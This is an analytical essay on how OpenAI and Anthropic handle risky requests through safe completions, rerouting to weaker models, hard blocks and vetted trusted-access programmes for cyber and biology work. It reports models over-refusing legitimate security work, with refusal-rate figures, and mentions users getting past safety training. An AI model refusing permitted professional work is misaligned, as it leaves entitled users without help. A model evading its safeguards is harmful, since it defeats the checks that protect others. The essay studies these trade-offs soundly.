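OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes safe completion, a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 to try to avoid the choice between a full answer and a refusal. Under the older method, the model either complied fully or refused, depending on whether it judged the prompt harmful. Safe completion instead scores the model's answer. It penalises answers that break OpenAI's safety policies, more heavily for severe violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. A refusal can also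 earn a reward if it gives a reason and offers safe alternatives.

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a technical question about setting off fireworks, which could come from a display operator or someone making a bomb. Its earlier model o3 treated the question as innocent and gave the full calculation. GPT-5 said it wouldn't give detailed instructions, then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

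In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and its unsafe answers were less severe. OpenAI also reports controlled experiments, which help isolate the effect of the safety training, since GPT-5 differed from o3 in other ways too. However, these are the company's own results, and they concern the model's answers. The model still has its full abilities, so someone who gets past the safety training may be able to use all of them. With Fable 5, that person would also have to get past the classifiers.

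The method works best when a general explanation is useful and only the details are dangerous, as with many questions in chemistry and biology. It works less well for exploits, because a tester who needs working code gets little from an overview. It also works less well for the fireworks operator, who mainly needed the numbers that were left out. GPT-5's answer at least made clear what was missing, unlike the hidden limits that Anthropic briefly put on Fable 5.

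Safe completion may also lead to fewer automatic retries. A partial answer reaches a developer's software as ordinary text, so a gateway that checks for a refusal code would normally accept it and not try the next model. The user can still take the unanswered part elsewhere.

A provider can combine the two methods by training the primary model to give partial answers and adding a classifier for the worst cases. OpenAI already uses several such layers. It is harder to decide what to do for people whose legitimate work requires the dangerous details.

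### Trusted access

Rerouting works poorly for professionals who need a dangerous skill for legitimate work. It protects against misuse because the fallback model is worse at that skill, and it serves harmless users well when the fallback model is good at what they need. A student whose question about cells merely resembled something dangerous can still get a good answer, but a penetration tester needs the same skill as an attacker and loses as much when a weaker model answers.

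Anthropic's advice to users reflects this. On its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic tells people doing cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates, and doesn't recommend the models for professional biology or drug development. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Trusted access is the more suitable alternative for them because it depends on who is asking rather than how the request looks.

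Anthropic runs two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program first offered Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions on defensive security work. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted organisations models with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while the other safeguards stay on. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop access to Mythos 5.1 for biology work, and had enrolled the first participants by September. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos access through either programme.

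The programmes still have gaps. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. Opus 5.5 wasn't available through the cybersecurity programme in early November, although vetted users of Opus 4.8 could move to Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. A researcher may therefore have to choose between the newest model in a line and an older one that will do the work.

Anthropic also offers a form of access that restricts the task more than the person. Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for people to review. Anthropic decides what the product does with the stronger model's abilities. This seems a good option for firms that mainly want their own code checked, but it won't suit testers who have to write attacks.

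OpenAI began its programme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company acknowledged that restrictions had created friction for people acting in good faith. The programme relies on identity and trust to tell defenders from attackers, and its members still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red offers specialist models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse riskier dual-use work less often.

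OpenAI compared how often each model completed the advanced requests in an internal set, such as building chains of exploits and bypassing authentication.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards made almost no difference on these requests. Sol's training alone made it refuse, so a vetted tester needed both a differently trained model and an exemption from the monitoring. This complicates any scheme, including rerouting, that acts only on classifier refusals.

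The completion rates depend more on whether a model refuses than on its skill. Sol under Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench's standard setting and on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Sol evidently does some exploit work in a controlled test, so its 2.0% completion rate doesn't show how often it refuses advanced security tasks in general. OpenAI wrote the requests and published only the overall rates, so outsiders can't tell how typical the requests are.

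Trusted access requires legitimate users to spend time and give up some privacy. OpenAI requires identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal statements, and since September it has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists a price of $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and access needs separate approval. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, $8 and $40, so the extra burden on its customers is mainly paperwork and waiting.

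A student or an independent researcher may have no organisation to vouch for them. Providers also take on more risk with each person they admit. A vetted account can be stolen, and OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards can do harm through misuse or their own misbehaviour. Trusted access therefore works better alongside rerouting than in place of it. With both, vetted professionals can get the stronger model and everyone else can still get an answer without applying.

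### Matching the response to the refusal

| What the provider wants to do | Most suitable response | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold one model's exceptional skill | Rerouting to a weaker model, with trusted access for professionals | A weaker answer, or the effort of vetting |
| Keep dangerous content from everyone | Hard block | No answer when the classifier is wrong |
| Withhold only the dangerous details | Safe completion | The details they needed |
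| Keep the model's reasoning private | Hard block | Time spent rewording |
| Slow down and detect attackers | Records and limits on attempts, with or without rerouting | Some privacy, and delays for people who trigger many refusals |

In biology, a provider may need several of these measures at once. Anthropic can hard-block a request for help with a weapon, send a virology question to a weaker model and give a vetted laboratory access to Mythos. But a classifier has to tell these requests apart, and a weapons developer will try to look like the laboratory. When the classification is uncertain, the response should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A possible weapons question justifies a hard block at a much lower probability of harm than a possible exploit for a minor flaw does.

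### Whether blocked users go elsewhere

Rerouting would have a further advantage if hard blocks drove people to services with weaker safeguards. In February, OpenAI expected many capable cybersecurity models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, which would give blocked users alternatives. That makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that hard blocks cause people to switch.

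Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). Perla's business benefits when customers spread their work across providers, and he didn't say that his users had chosen less guarded ones. The interventions he mentioned may have included reroutes as well as refusals, since Fable 5 used both. If so, his remark suggests that weaker answers can also drive customers away.

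The suspension of Fable 5 in June might have provided better evidence, because it cut off everyone at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that around 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the government's restrictions took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. The letter shows that the researchers valued the model, but not what they used while it was gone.

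The claim is still a conjecture. A provider could test part of it by randomly giving some users a hard block and others a fallback after the same kind of refusal, then comparing how many stopped using the service. The provider would still need a survey, or data from a gateway, to find out where those users went. Some might only switch to another model from the same company. For example, biologists who disliked the fallbacks on Fable 5 could avoid them by choosing Opus 5.

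Even a clear effect on customers might be weak evidence about misuse. When a harmless programmer moves to a less guarded model, the provider loses a sale but nobody is put in danger. The safety question is whether misusers who would have stayed after a reroute leave after a hard block and get more help elsewhere.
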